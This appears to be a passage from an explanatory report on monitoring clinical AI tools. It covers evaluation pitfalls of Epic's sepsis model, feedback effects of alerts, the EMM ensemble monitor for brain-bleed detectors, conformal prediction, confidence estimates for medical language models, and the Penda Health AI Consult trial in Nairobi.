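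Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They evaluated the original model three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, each time discarding more of the late predictions. In the last evaluation, they kept only predictions made before staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests someone already suspected sepsis.

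| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria.

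Some of the drop occurs because the record contains less information of every kind early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used no orders from clinicians, only facts such as vital signs and age, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, by 0.15 compared with 0.09, which fits the suspicion that it relied on clinicians' behaviour, but the lack of early information alone could explain much of its decline. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in working clinics and published evidence that it improved patient outcomes.

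The time when a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis may also be a poor prediction target. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria of Sepsis-3, a widely used definition. Because all eight patients had sepsis, the clinicians may have been more willing to treat than they would be on a ward. Still, an alert three hours before the formal onset could come four hours after clinicians would have started antibiotics.

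### The revised model and its alerts

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on data from their own patients. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

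The revised model is better than the original at ranking patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both on 227,091 stays in four US health systems. The revised model's AUC was higher at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so one copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the score for them. At Michigan, this excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

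Dutta and colleagues repeated the timing test on a locally trained copy of the model in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they kept only predictions made before blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate test. The revised model therefore seems to detect some signs of sepsis before treatment begins, though less well than its headline AUC suggests.

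Because sepsis is rare and the software scores every patient many times a day, most alerts are still false alarms even when it ranks patients well. In the four health systems, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how the method of counting can hide this. They ran the revised model, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The usual method takes only the highest score from each stay, using the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it and the whole stay for those who didn't. By that method, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they evaluated it hour by hour, as staff would experience the alerts,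 it had an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

Many hospitals reduce the burden of alerts by muting new ones for several hours after one appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis. An audit of the scores alone would miss this fault because it comes from settings the hospital adds to the model.

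### When a correct alert looks like a false alarm

Staff never saw the scores in the Boston and Mass General Brigham studies. When staff do see the scores, they act on them and change the outcomes. Suppose the model flags 100 patients and correctly gives each a 40% risk, meaning that 40 of them would develop sepsis without prompt care. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of those cases, the hospital records only 20, and the model appears to overestimate risk twofold even though it was correct. The hospital has an outcome for every patient, whereas a court can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the hospital's outcomes come after treatment, so they don't show how many patients would have developed sepsis without it.

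A drift monitor would raise an alarm but could not distinguish this success from a real fall in risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint, simulated the effect by editing the data behind a published hospital model as if its alerts had led to extra treatment. The AUC fell further when doctors acted more often and when the treatment worked better, although the predictions had not changed.

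A model retrained on such records estimates these patients' risk at 20%. If the hospital sends alerts at 30%, the alerts stop, prompt care stops with them, and sepsis again develops in 40 of every 100 patients. The next round of retraining would restore the 40% estimate and the alerts, and the cycle would repeat even if nobody made a mistake.

Alerts can also raise the number of recorded sepsis cases. Sepsis-3 requires signs of organ damage together with a suspected infection, and researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for ten patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, the hospital records ten more cases of sepsis, and the alerts count as correct predictions. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but they note that the sepsis rate at each site stayed in line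 with its history and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the original model. The steady rate is weak evidence against inflation, because the alerts could have prevented about as many cases as they added.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A fall in measured accuracy can therefore be good news, and a rise can be bad news. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients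 it was helping.

To put numbers on it, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing: survive six months | Fast-growing: survive six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone treated | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing treated | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die, and the AUC rises because the two groups now differ more. The prediction that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly has helped cause that outcome. A calibration check would show that survival in this group had dropped from 50% to 30%. If the centre then recalibrated the model to predict 30%, the check would pass and the policy would seem better justified.

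Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple case with one yes-or-no feature, one yes-or-no treatment, and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. If no one was treated before and the model directs treatment to high-risk patients, a lower AUC after deployment means that the model helped, and a higher AUC means that it did harm. They also show that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because outcomes have not changed. In real sepsis care, doctors already treated many patients without the model, so a hospital can't tell from the AUC alone whether the model helped or did harm, and needs to know what would have happened without the alert.

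### Ways to recover the missing outcome

The simplest approach is to check the model using only the flagged patients whom doctors did not treat. This assumes that, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat was unrelated to risk, but doctors try to treat the patients at highest risk. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged patients would develop sepsis without treatment, and doctors treat 70 patients, including 36 of those 40. Only four of the 30 untreated patients then develop sepsis, a rate of 13%, so a model that correctly predicted 40% appears to overestimate risk threefold. As doctors come to trust the alerts more, they also leave fewer untreated patients to check the model against.

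An auditor can instead model the treatment. Simply adding it to the predictors tends to backfire, according to Ansari and colleagues, because doctors treat sicker patients and the model learns that treatment goes with higher risk. They propose correcting the records with a separate estimate of how much the alerts changed the outcome:

risk without the model, if flagged = observed risk, if flagged − CE / share flagged

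CE is the change the model caused in the overall sepsis rate. If the 100 flagged patients are among 1,000 in the hospital and the alerts prevented 20 cases, CE is −20/1,000 = −0.02. The corrected risk is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40, which is what the model predicted.

CE is hard to estimate. The auditor has to estimate how much treatment lowers risk and compare how many patients doctors treated before and after the alerts began. In the example, treatment lowers a flagged patient's risk by 20 percentage points. If the auditor's estimate is only 10 points, the corrected risk is 30% and the model still looks wrong. This error is likely if the treated patients were sicker in ways that the records don't capture, and no test on the same data can rule that out. The method performed well in simulations, but it covers only models that make a single prediction per patient and affect care only through alerts.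 Epic's model rescores patients every 15 minutes, so the method doesn't yet apply to it.

Hospitals could also track whether patients do better, instead of whether the predictions were right. That is the most important question, but many things besides the model affect survival. A before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts based on Epic's model began. Dutta and colleagues call it the only study to show a possible benefit from the model, but consider it prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff watching for sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases. If a hospital has 100 sepsis patients of whom 20 die, and then also diagnoses 40 mild cases of whom two die, its mortality falls from 20% to about 16% even though no lives were saved. A lack of improvement is just as hard to interpret,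 since staff may be ignoring a good model or the treatment may not work.

Withholding some alerts at random avoids most of these assumptions. The patients without alerts form a hold-out set, which shows what happens without the model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) points out that a random hold-out set works like a clinical trial, so it can show whether the alerts help as well as whether the scores are right. Such a set would have shown that the radiotherapy policy was harmful, because patients treated without regard to the model would have lived longer.

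Withholding alerts leaves some patients without a warning that might have saved them. To measure a 40% risk to within 10 percentage points either way, a hospital would have to withhold about 92 alerts. About 37 of those patients would develop sepsis, and prompt care would have prevented about 18 of those cases. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives methods for finding the holdout set size that best balances the harm to the patients in it against the benefit of a better model for everyone else.

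*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that using a hold-out set should be compared with the alternatives, which are to let the model become outdated or to update it on distorted records. Where a hospital has not recorded how doctors responded to the scores, a hold-out set may be the only workable way to update the model. But the paper requires that the risk of harm be acceptable and that the hold-out set respect patients' autonomy and treat them fairly. Ansari and colleagues add that once the alerts have become part of standard care, withholding them may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the resources they receive.

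The easiest time to collect outcomes that alerts haven't affected is therefore before launch. The Boston and Mass General Brigham teams could do this without taking alerts away from anyone. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently at their four sites, but the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care.

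## Estimating confidence in a single brain scan or language-model answer

Drift charts and hold-out sets show how well a model works across hundreds of patients, often weeks after doctors have treated them. A radiologist reading one head scan needs to know how far to trust the software on that scan, and a confidence estimate offers a guide before anyone knows the outcome. Some programs calculate the estimate from numbers inside the model, while others run the same case through several models and count how many agree. Language models can also write a confidence figure next to their answer.

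### Five more readings of the same scan

Bleeding inside the skull, or intracranial haemorrhage, is an emergency that doctors usually look for with a CT scan of the head. Commercial software can report whether the scan shows a bleed, but these products are closed, so hospitals can't see the model's internal figures or its training data. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from a radiology laboratory at Stanford University, describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), which monitors such software without access to either.

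The laboratory trained five image-recognition networks of different designs on 18,370 head scans from a public competition, about 41% of which showed a bleed. The commercial detector and the five networks each separately classify a new scan as showing a bleed or not. EMM counts how many of the five networks agree with the detector and uses thresholds to convert that count into one of three labels.

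| Networks that match the detector | Detector reports a bleed | Detector reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 | Similar | Similar |
| 1 or 2 | Decreased | Similar |
| 0 | Decreased | Decreased |

The labels are relative to the detector's usual accuracy, so "similar" means that the radiologist should trust the result about as much as any other from this product. The researchers set the thresholds with advice from radiologists, after checking the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. A reported bleed is labelled "decreased confidence" when three of the five networks contradict it, but a negative result gets that label only when all five do. Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that the radiologist sees the label as a red, yellow or green signal while reading the scan. The radiologist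 can set aside a result with decreased confidence and read the scan in the conventional way.

### The test on 2,919 scans

The researchers ran EMM on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The detector was a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Detector's result | The five networks | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
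|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All agreed | 632 | 21 | 3% |
| Bleed | At least one disagreed | 151 | 39 | 21% |
| No bleed | All agreed | 847 | 117 | 12% |
| No bleed | At least one disagreed | 697 | 415 | 37% |
| Either | All agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| Either | At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Agreement clearly carries information. The detector was wrong four times as often when at least one network disagreed as when all five agreed.

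The detector made 592 errors, and all five networks agreed with it on 138 of them, or 23%. In 117 of those 138 cases, the detector and all five networks missed a bleed. A radiologist who sees full agreement needs to know how often unanimous results were wrong, which was in 138 of 1,617 cases, or 8.5%. The preprint plays down this risk by giving the 138 errors as 4% of all 2,919 cases (the correct figure is 4.7%), most of which contained no error for EMM to find. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* calls this share "a small minority".

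These shares depend on how common bleeds are. In the test set, 45% of scans showed a bleed, far more than a hospital would usually see. If the detector and the networks performed the same way on a set with 5% bleeds, a unanimous "no bleed" would be wrong less than 1% of the time. A unanimous "bleed" would be wrong about 34% of the time, compared with about 54% for a positive result from the detector alone. "Increased confidence" should therefore not be read as "high confidence". The 34% figure is rough because it rests on only 21 false positives.

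### Errors that all six models share

The detector misreads about 20% of scans. If each of the five networks also misread 20% at random, regardless of the detector's errors, all five would repeat a given detector error with a probability of 0.2^5, or about one in 3,000. There would probably be no error among the 592 that all five repeated. For all five to repeat 23% of the errors independently, each would have to repeat about 75% of them, since 0.75^5 ≈ 0.24.

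Much of the overlap comes from the scans. Fang and colleagues found that the unanimous errors mostly involved very faint bleeds, or features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits and tumours. In a subset of 281 scans that radiologists had labelled in detail, blood volume was by far the best predictor of full agreement on scans with a bleed. So agreement partly measures how easy a scan is to read, and a sixth or seventh network would probably get the same scans wrong.

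Shared training data can add to the overlap. All five networks learned from one dataset, so a type of bleed that is rare or mislabelled there is a weak point for all of them. The detector's manufacturer has not disclosed its training data, which could include the same competition scans, although their licence forbids commercial use. The researchers ruled this out for a second detector, an open-source model, by retraining it on half of the competition data and training the networks on the other half. They suggest training future versions on artificial scans with faint bleeds and misleading features. Until a fix like this works, EMM may still give a green signal on a missed bleed. This is its most serious error, because it may persuade a radiologist to stop looking.

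The same laboratory has another monitor, which compares scans instead of counting votes. *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* (Carey) describes a network, trained on the hospital's own scans and written reports, that turns each scan into a list of numbers. The monitor then measures how far a new scan lies from scans on which there was no bleed and the commercial detector found none. In a test, the detector alone missed 206 of 567 bleeds, a sensitivity of 64%. With cut-offs chosen on separate data, the monitor raised sensitivity to 75%, or to 81% with more false positives.

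Manufacturers can read confidence from the model itself, so they do not need an outside monitor. Siemens Healthineers' prototype detector for brain bleeds gives each scan a confidence score from 50% to 100%, which combines how close the scan came to the decision threshold with a measure of the model's internal uncertainty. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested the detector on 2,960 scans at a German university hospital, where it missed 20 of 314 bleeds. Treating every scan with a score below 60% as a possible bleed significantly improved the AUC. The researchers chose 60% after trying cut-offs on these same scans, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. Such a score also cannot flag a bleed that the model misses with high confidence.

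### When a warning is worth the radiologist's time

A red signal on a correct result is a false alarm, and the radiologist takes a careful second look for nothing. Fang and colleagues compared these false alarms with the improvement in accuracy, assuming that the radiologist always reads flagged scans correctly. They resampled their scans to imitate places where 30%, 15% and 5% of scans show a bleed.

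| Share of scans with a bleed | Positive results: gain in accuracy | Positive results: false alarms | Negative results: gain in accuracy | Negative results: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The gains are relative to the detector's accuracy without EMM. As bleeds become rarer, the gains grow for positive results, because more of them are false, but shrink for negative results. At 5% prevalence, the detector's negative results are already 98% accurate, so 1,000 of them contain only about 20 missed bleeds. The signals would find about four of these and send radiologists back to about 14 scans that the detector had read correctly. At 30% prevalence, 1,000 negative results contain about 150 missed bleeds, and the signals would find nearly 30, with about a dozen false alarms. False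 alarms outnumber the bleeds found at low prevalence because almost every negative result is then a clean scan, and the five networks wrongly contradict about the same share of clean scans at every prevalence.

Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings on negative results are worthwhile only at 30%. Their comparison gives a missed bleed and an unneeded second look the same weight, which few hospitals would do. Three or four extra looks for each bleed found is far fewer than the up to 49 fruitless scans per clot accepted under the 2% threshold for clots. But warnings would help less than these figures suggest, because radiologists read these scans anyway and would find some of the missed bleeds without a warning, and they do not always get a second look right. A trial with radiologists could measure both effects, but this study did not include one.

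A hospital also needs to know which row of the table applies to it, and the preprint gives conflicting figures. Its results section links 30% to the emergency department, 15% to inpatients and 5% to outpatients. Its methods section, using 8,935 scans from 2024, gives 6.5% for the emergency department, 34.8% for inpatients and 9.1% for outpatients. If the methods section's figures are right, the emergency department is a place where warnings on negative results do worst by the researchers' own measure, although Stanford Medicine's announcement recommends them there.

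### From the test to hospital use

*npj Digital Medicine* published the study in October 2025, and the results Carey reports from it match those in the preprint. The test was retrospective, and no radiologist saw an EMM signal while caring for a patient, so it cannot show whether the signals change diagnoses or whether radiologists learn to ignore the red ones. The thresholds also seem to come from the same 2,919 scans as the results, which would make the results look better than they would on new scans.

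Stanford Medicine's announcement discusses only what EMM could become. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), urges policymakers to consider requiring suppliers to provide monitoring but names no hospital that uses EMM. The laboratory does have a research partnership on AI monitoring with Radiology Partners, a large US radiology practice, but Stanford Medicine's *Stanford Radiology AI Development and Evaluation Lab Announces Strategic Partnership* does not mention EMM.

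A hospital building its own version would need labelled scans for each kind of product it monitors. The brief reports diminishing returns beyond about a quarter of the training data, some 4,600 scans, and recommends using four or five networks. It also reports that EMM's performance differed by sex, age and race, probably because the training data had few examples from some groups. A hospital would therefore have to check the signals separately for each group.

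Hospitals could also use EMM to monitor for drift before outcomes are known. In the test, all five networks agreed with the detector on 55% of scans. If that share dropped after a hospital bought a new scanner, staff would know the same week that something had changed. The share would not drop if the new images caused the detector and the networks to make the same errors.

### Conformal prediction

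EMM's labels come with no guarantee about how often a green result is right. Conformal prediction does offer a guarantee, by replacing a single answer with a set of possible answers. The user chooses a coverage level, such as 90%, and the method makes the sets large enough to contain the true answer at least that often. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works in four steps. Suppose a model predicts whether patients have a disease:

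1. Take patients whom the model has not seen in training and whose diagnosis is known, for example 60 of them.
2. For each, subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. This score is close to 0 if the model was confident and right, and close to 1 if it was confident and wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (60 + 1) × 0.9 = 54.9, rounded up to 55. This is the cut-off.
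4. For a new patient, score each possible diagnosis in the same way and keep those at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.70, the method keeps any diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with a 90% chance of disease gets the set {disease}. A patient with a 60% chance gets {disease, no disease}, so the doctor knows the prediction is too uncertain to exclude either diagnosis. With a cut-off below 0.5, some patients get an empty set because neither diagnosis is probable enough.

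The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 60. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 61 positions in the order, so the probability that it falls in the first 55 is 55/61, or 90.2%. A poor model gets the same coverage, but with larger, less useful sets.

But the guarantee is an average over patients, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. If 900 patients have a common form of the disease and 100 have a rare one, the method could cover 850 of the first group and only 50 of the second and still reach 90%. The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the earlier ones, which fails when a hospital's patients change or when the model is used at another hospital.

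*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how far coverage can fall on data from another hospital. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease, a lasting loss of kidney function, using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. On 61 patients held back from that dataset, all five models had an AUC of 1.00, and four reached the 90% coverage target. On a public demonstration dataset of 100 patients from a Boston hospital, 97 of whom had the necessary blood test, the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and coverage fell to between 21% and 25%.

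The test was deliberately harsh, and Eniolade presents it as a stress test. In the Indian data, 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from India. Because the Boston group had only 97 patients, 23 of them with the disease, the results give almost no evidence of how these models would perform in an ordinary hospital.

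Eniolade suggests that a fall in coverage can alert a hospital that a model is being used outside its valid range, but the hospital can't measure coverage until it knows the true diagnoses. It can see the size of the prediction sets immediately, which in this test would have warned staff about XGBoost but not about logistic regression. XGBoost left 3% of the Indian patients and 53% of the Boston patients with an empty set, a change that staff could have seen on the first day. Logistic regression gave every Boston patient a single diagnosis, which looks like certainty, but it was right for only 23 of the 97, the same number it would have got right by calling everyone diseased.

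The hospital could restore the coverage by choosing a new cut-off using its own patients. But with models that rank patients no better than chance, most prediction sets would probably then contain both diagnoses.

### Stated confidence and token probability

A language model's answer to a medical question raises the same problem as the detector's reading of a scan, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. The easiest estimate to get is stated confidence, where the user asks the model to rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. A second estimate comes from how the model generates text. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% and then answers A, its token probability for that answer is 70%.

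*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probabilities with the models' stated confidence on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The study ran nine models in 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and open models from Meta, Microsoft and Google. Stated confidence was nearly useless for most of them. GPT-3.5 typically rated its confidence at 100 out of 100 but answered only about 60% of the questions correctly.

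The researchers used the AUC to measure how well each estimate separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. Token probability did better in all nine models, with an AUC of 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.87 for GPT-4o. It also did better on questions from India, China, Taiwan and France, though its AUC was below 0.60 for two small models on the mainland Chinese questions.

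GPT-4o answered 89% of the study's questions correctly. If a hospital saw the same accuracy and had people review every answer below the best cut-off for each estimate, 110 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong before review.

| Estimate used | Answers to review | Wrong answers among them | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | about 384 | about 81 | 95% |
| Token probability | about 283 | about 96 | 98% |

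A random sample of 283 answers would contain about 31 wrong ones, so token probability is a real help, but people would still have to check about 187 correct answers to find the 96 errors. Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same questions they tested, so results would probably be somewhat worse on new questions. For GPT-4o, the best cut-off rounds to 100%, so a very small difference in token probability can decide whether an answer is accepted or checked.

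Token probabilities are also not always available. The researchers had to leave out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini because neither supplied them at the time. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 ways of estimating confidence in medical consultations, and 16 of them work only on open models because they need access to the model's internal figures.

Free text is harder to score than a single letter. One common measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in an answer:

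perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability of each token. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.4. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. The middle token's probability may be only 0.5 because two phrases for the same disease were equally likely. In that case, perplexity mixes uncertainty about the wording with uncertainty about the diagnosis.

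### Newer models on 20 medical specialties

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested stated confidence in later models. They drew 100 multiple-choice questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model first answered the question and then, in response to a second prompt, rated the answer from 0 to 100. The researchers measured the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

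ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in 80 answers, of which 68 (85%) are right, and 70% confidence in another 20, of which 14 (70%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

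| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |

More accurate models were not always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error and the third-highest accuracy.

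Averages also hid differences between medical specialties. Across the six models, the mean ECE was 0.041 for questions on skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Each specialty had only 100 questions, the same ones for every model, so a few ambiguous questions could have shifted the results for all six models in the same direction. Boie and colleagues did not control for question difficulty, and they say their explanations for the differences are untested. A hospital that uses a language model in one specialty should still test it in that specialty before relying on an overall figure.

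A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help find errors. For example, a model that is right 89% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 89% has an ECE of zero, but its ratings are no help in choosing which answers to check. The table therefore doesn't show whether newer models have overcome the weakness that Bentegeac and colleagues found in sorting right answers from wrong ones.

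Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes methods that reward a model according to a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score for stating the true probability of being right. With a logarithmic rule, a model that states 95% scores ln(0.95) ≈ −0.05 if it is right and ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0 if it is wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, it averages about −0.94 by stating 95% and about −0.61 by stating 70%, so training pushes the stated figure towards 70%. The paper reports no known earlier use of this kind of training on medical models that handle images as well as text.

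### Agreement across repeated answers

The third method estimates confidence by asking the model the same question several times and measuring how often the answers agree. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so their answers can vary. If eight out of ten answers name a blood clot in the lung, the agreement is 80%. The method works with closed models and with free-text answers, provided there is a way to recognise when two phrases mean the same diagnosis. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

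Measuring a language model's confidence by how often its repeated answers agree resembles EMM, but it has a weakness that EMM partly avoids. The Stanford networks had different designs, whereas repeated answers all come from one model, so a fact that the model learned wrongly will be wrong in nearly every answer. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement to measure confidence on clinical problems that the models often got wrong. Even the best performers, o1, Gemini-pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident, and smaller models were more so. On problems like these, a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly, and a hospital that relied on agreement would accept it.

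Asking several different models would make the errors less alike, though models trained on similar texts will still share some. As in the scan test, auditors can measure the overlap by counting how often, on questions the main model got wrong, all the others gave the same wrong answer.

### Questions that have no answer

Every question in the two examination tests had a correct option, but a real question may be impossible to answer as it stands. A doctor may ask for a child's dose and forget to give the child's weight, or a patient may ask about a drug that does not exist. The right response is then to say so.

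Token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and a model's stated confidence are not built to detect unsupported answers. The model divides probability among the available options, so one option can get 95% even if all of them are wrong. It can also give the same unsupported dose each time it is asked, and state high confidence in it.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether language models decline to answer when they should. A second language model classifies each response as abstaining or not. Saying "I don't know" or pointing out what is wrong with the question counts as abstaining, but a direct answer without a caveat does not. The paper finds that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fail on unanswerable questions. The test is general and dates from mid-2025, so it doesn't provide an error rate for medical use or for later models.

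A hospital can run a small test of whether its own language model answers questions that lack necessary information. Staff take questions with known answers, remove a fact that each answer depends on, such as the patient's weight in a dosing question, and count how often the model still gives a definite answer.

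## Software that checks each clinician's decision in Nairobi clinics

Language models can also check a person's decisions. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship, treat most of the patients. While a clinical officer types up a visit, a program called AI Consult sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a warning if the model finds a likely mistake. In a randomised trial, physicians gave higher ratings to notes by clinical officers who had these warnings, but the trial did not show that their patients did better.

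### One visit, field by field

The first version, from 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but overconfident clinicians might not ask for advice. Since January 2025, AI Consult has run automatically each time the clinician fills in and leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication).

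Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, reproduce the record of a 17-month-old child with diarrhoea:

1. The clinician entered the child's weight, heart rate and temperature. The notes recorded that the previous day's vomiting had stopped, that the child had passed several watery stools since morning, and that there was no dehydration.
2. The stool test found mucus but no blood or parasites.
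3. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites.
4. A red warning appeared, with the explanation that uncomplicated gastroenteritis does not call for metronidazole unless a test has found a parasite.
5. The clinician deleted the metronidazole and wrote down how much rehydration fluid to give after each loose stool.

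Penda's database stores the text that the model read, each response and the final record, so an auditor can see what changed.

The clinician could have kept the metronidazole, because a red warning is a pop-up that the clinician only has to acknowledge before continuing. A yellow warning appears as a bell that the clinician may leave unopened, and green appears as a tick. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning prompted her to check his heart because its rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the software's advice helpful about half the time.

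Penda set the criteria for red warnings. In early tests, gaps in the patient's history triggered so many of these warnings that Penda relaxed the criteria for history, but missing vital signs still trigger one.

### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the warnings with 49 who did not. It reports 39,849 visits in total, although the counts for its two groups add up to 39,579. For the comparison group, the model ran in "shadow mode", checking every record and logging its responses without displaying them.

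A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the warnings. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results start in March, by which time Penda had begun coaching clinicians to act on the warnings. The published reductions imply that treatment errors occurred in about 50% of visits with AI Consult and 57% without it, a relative reduction of 13%. For diagnostic errors, the figures were about 29% and 35%, a relative reduction of 16%.

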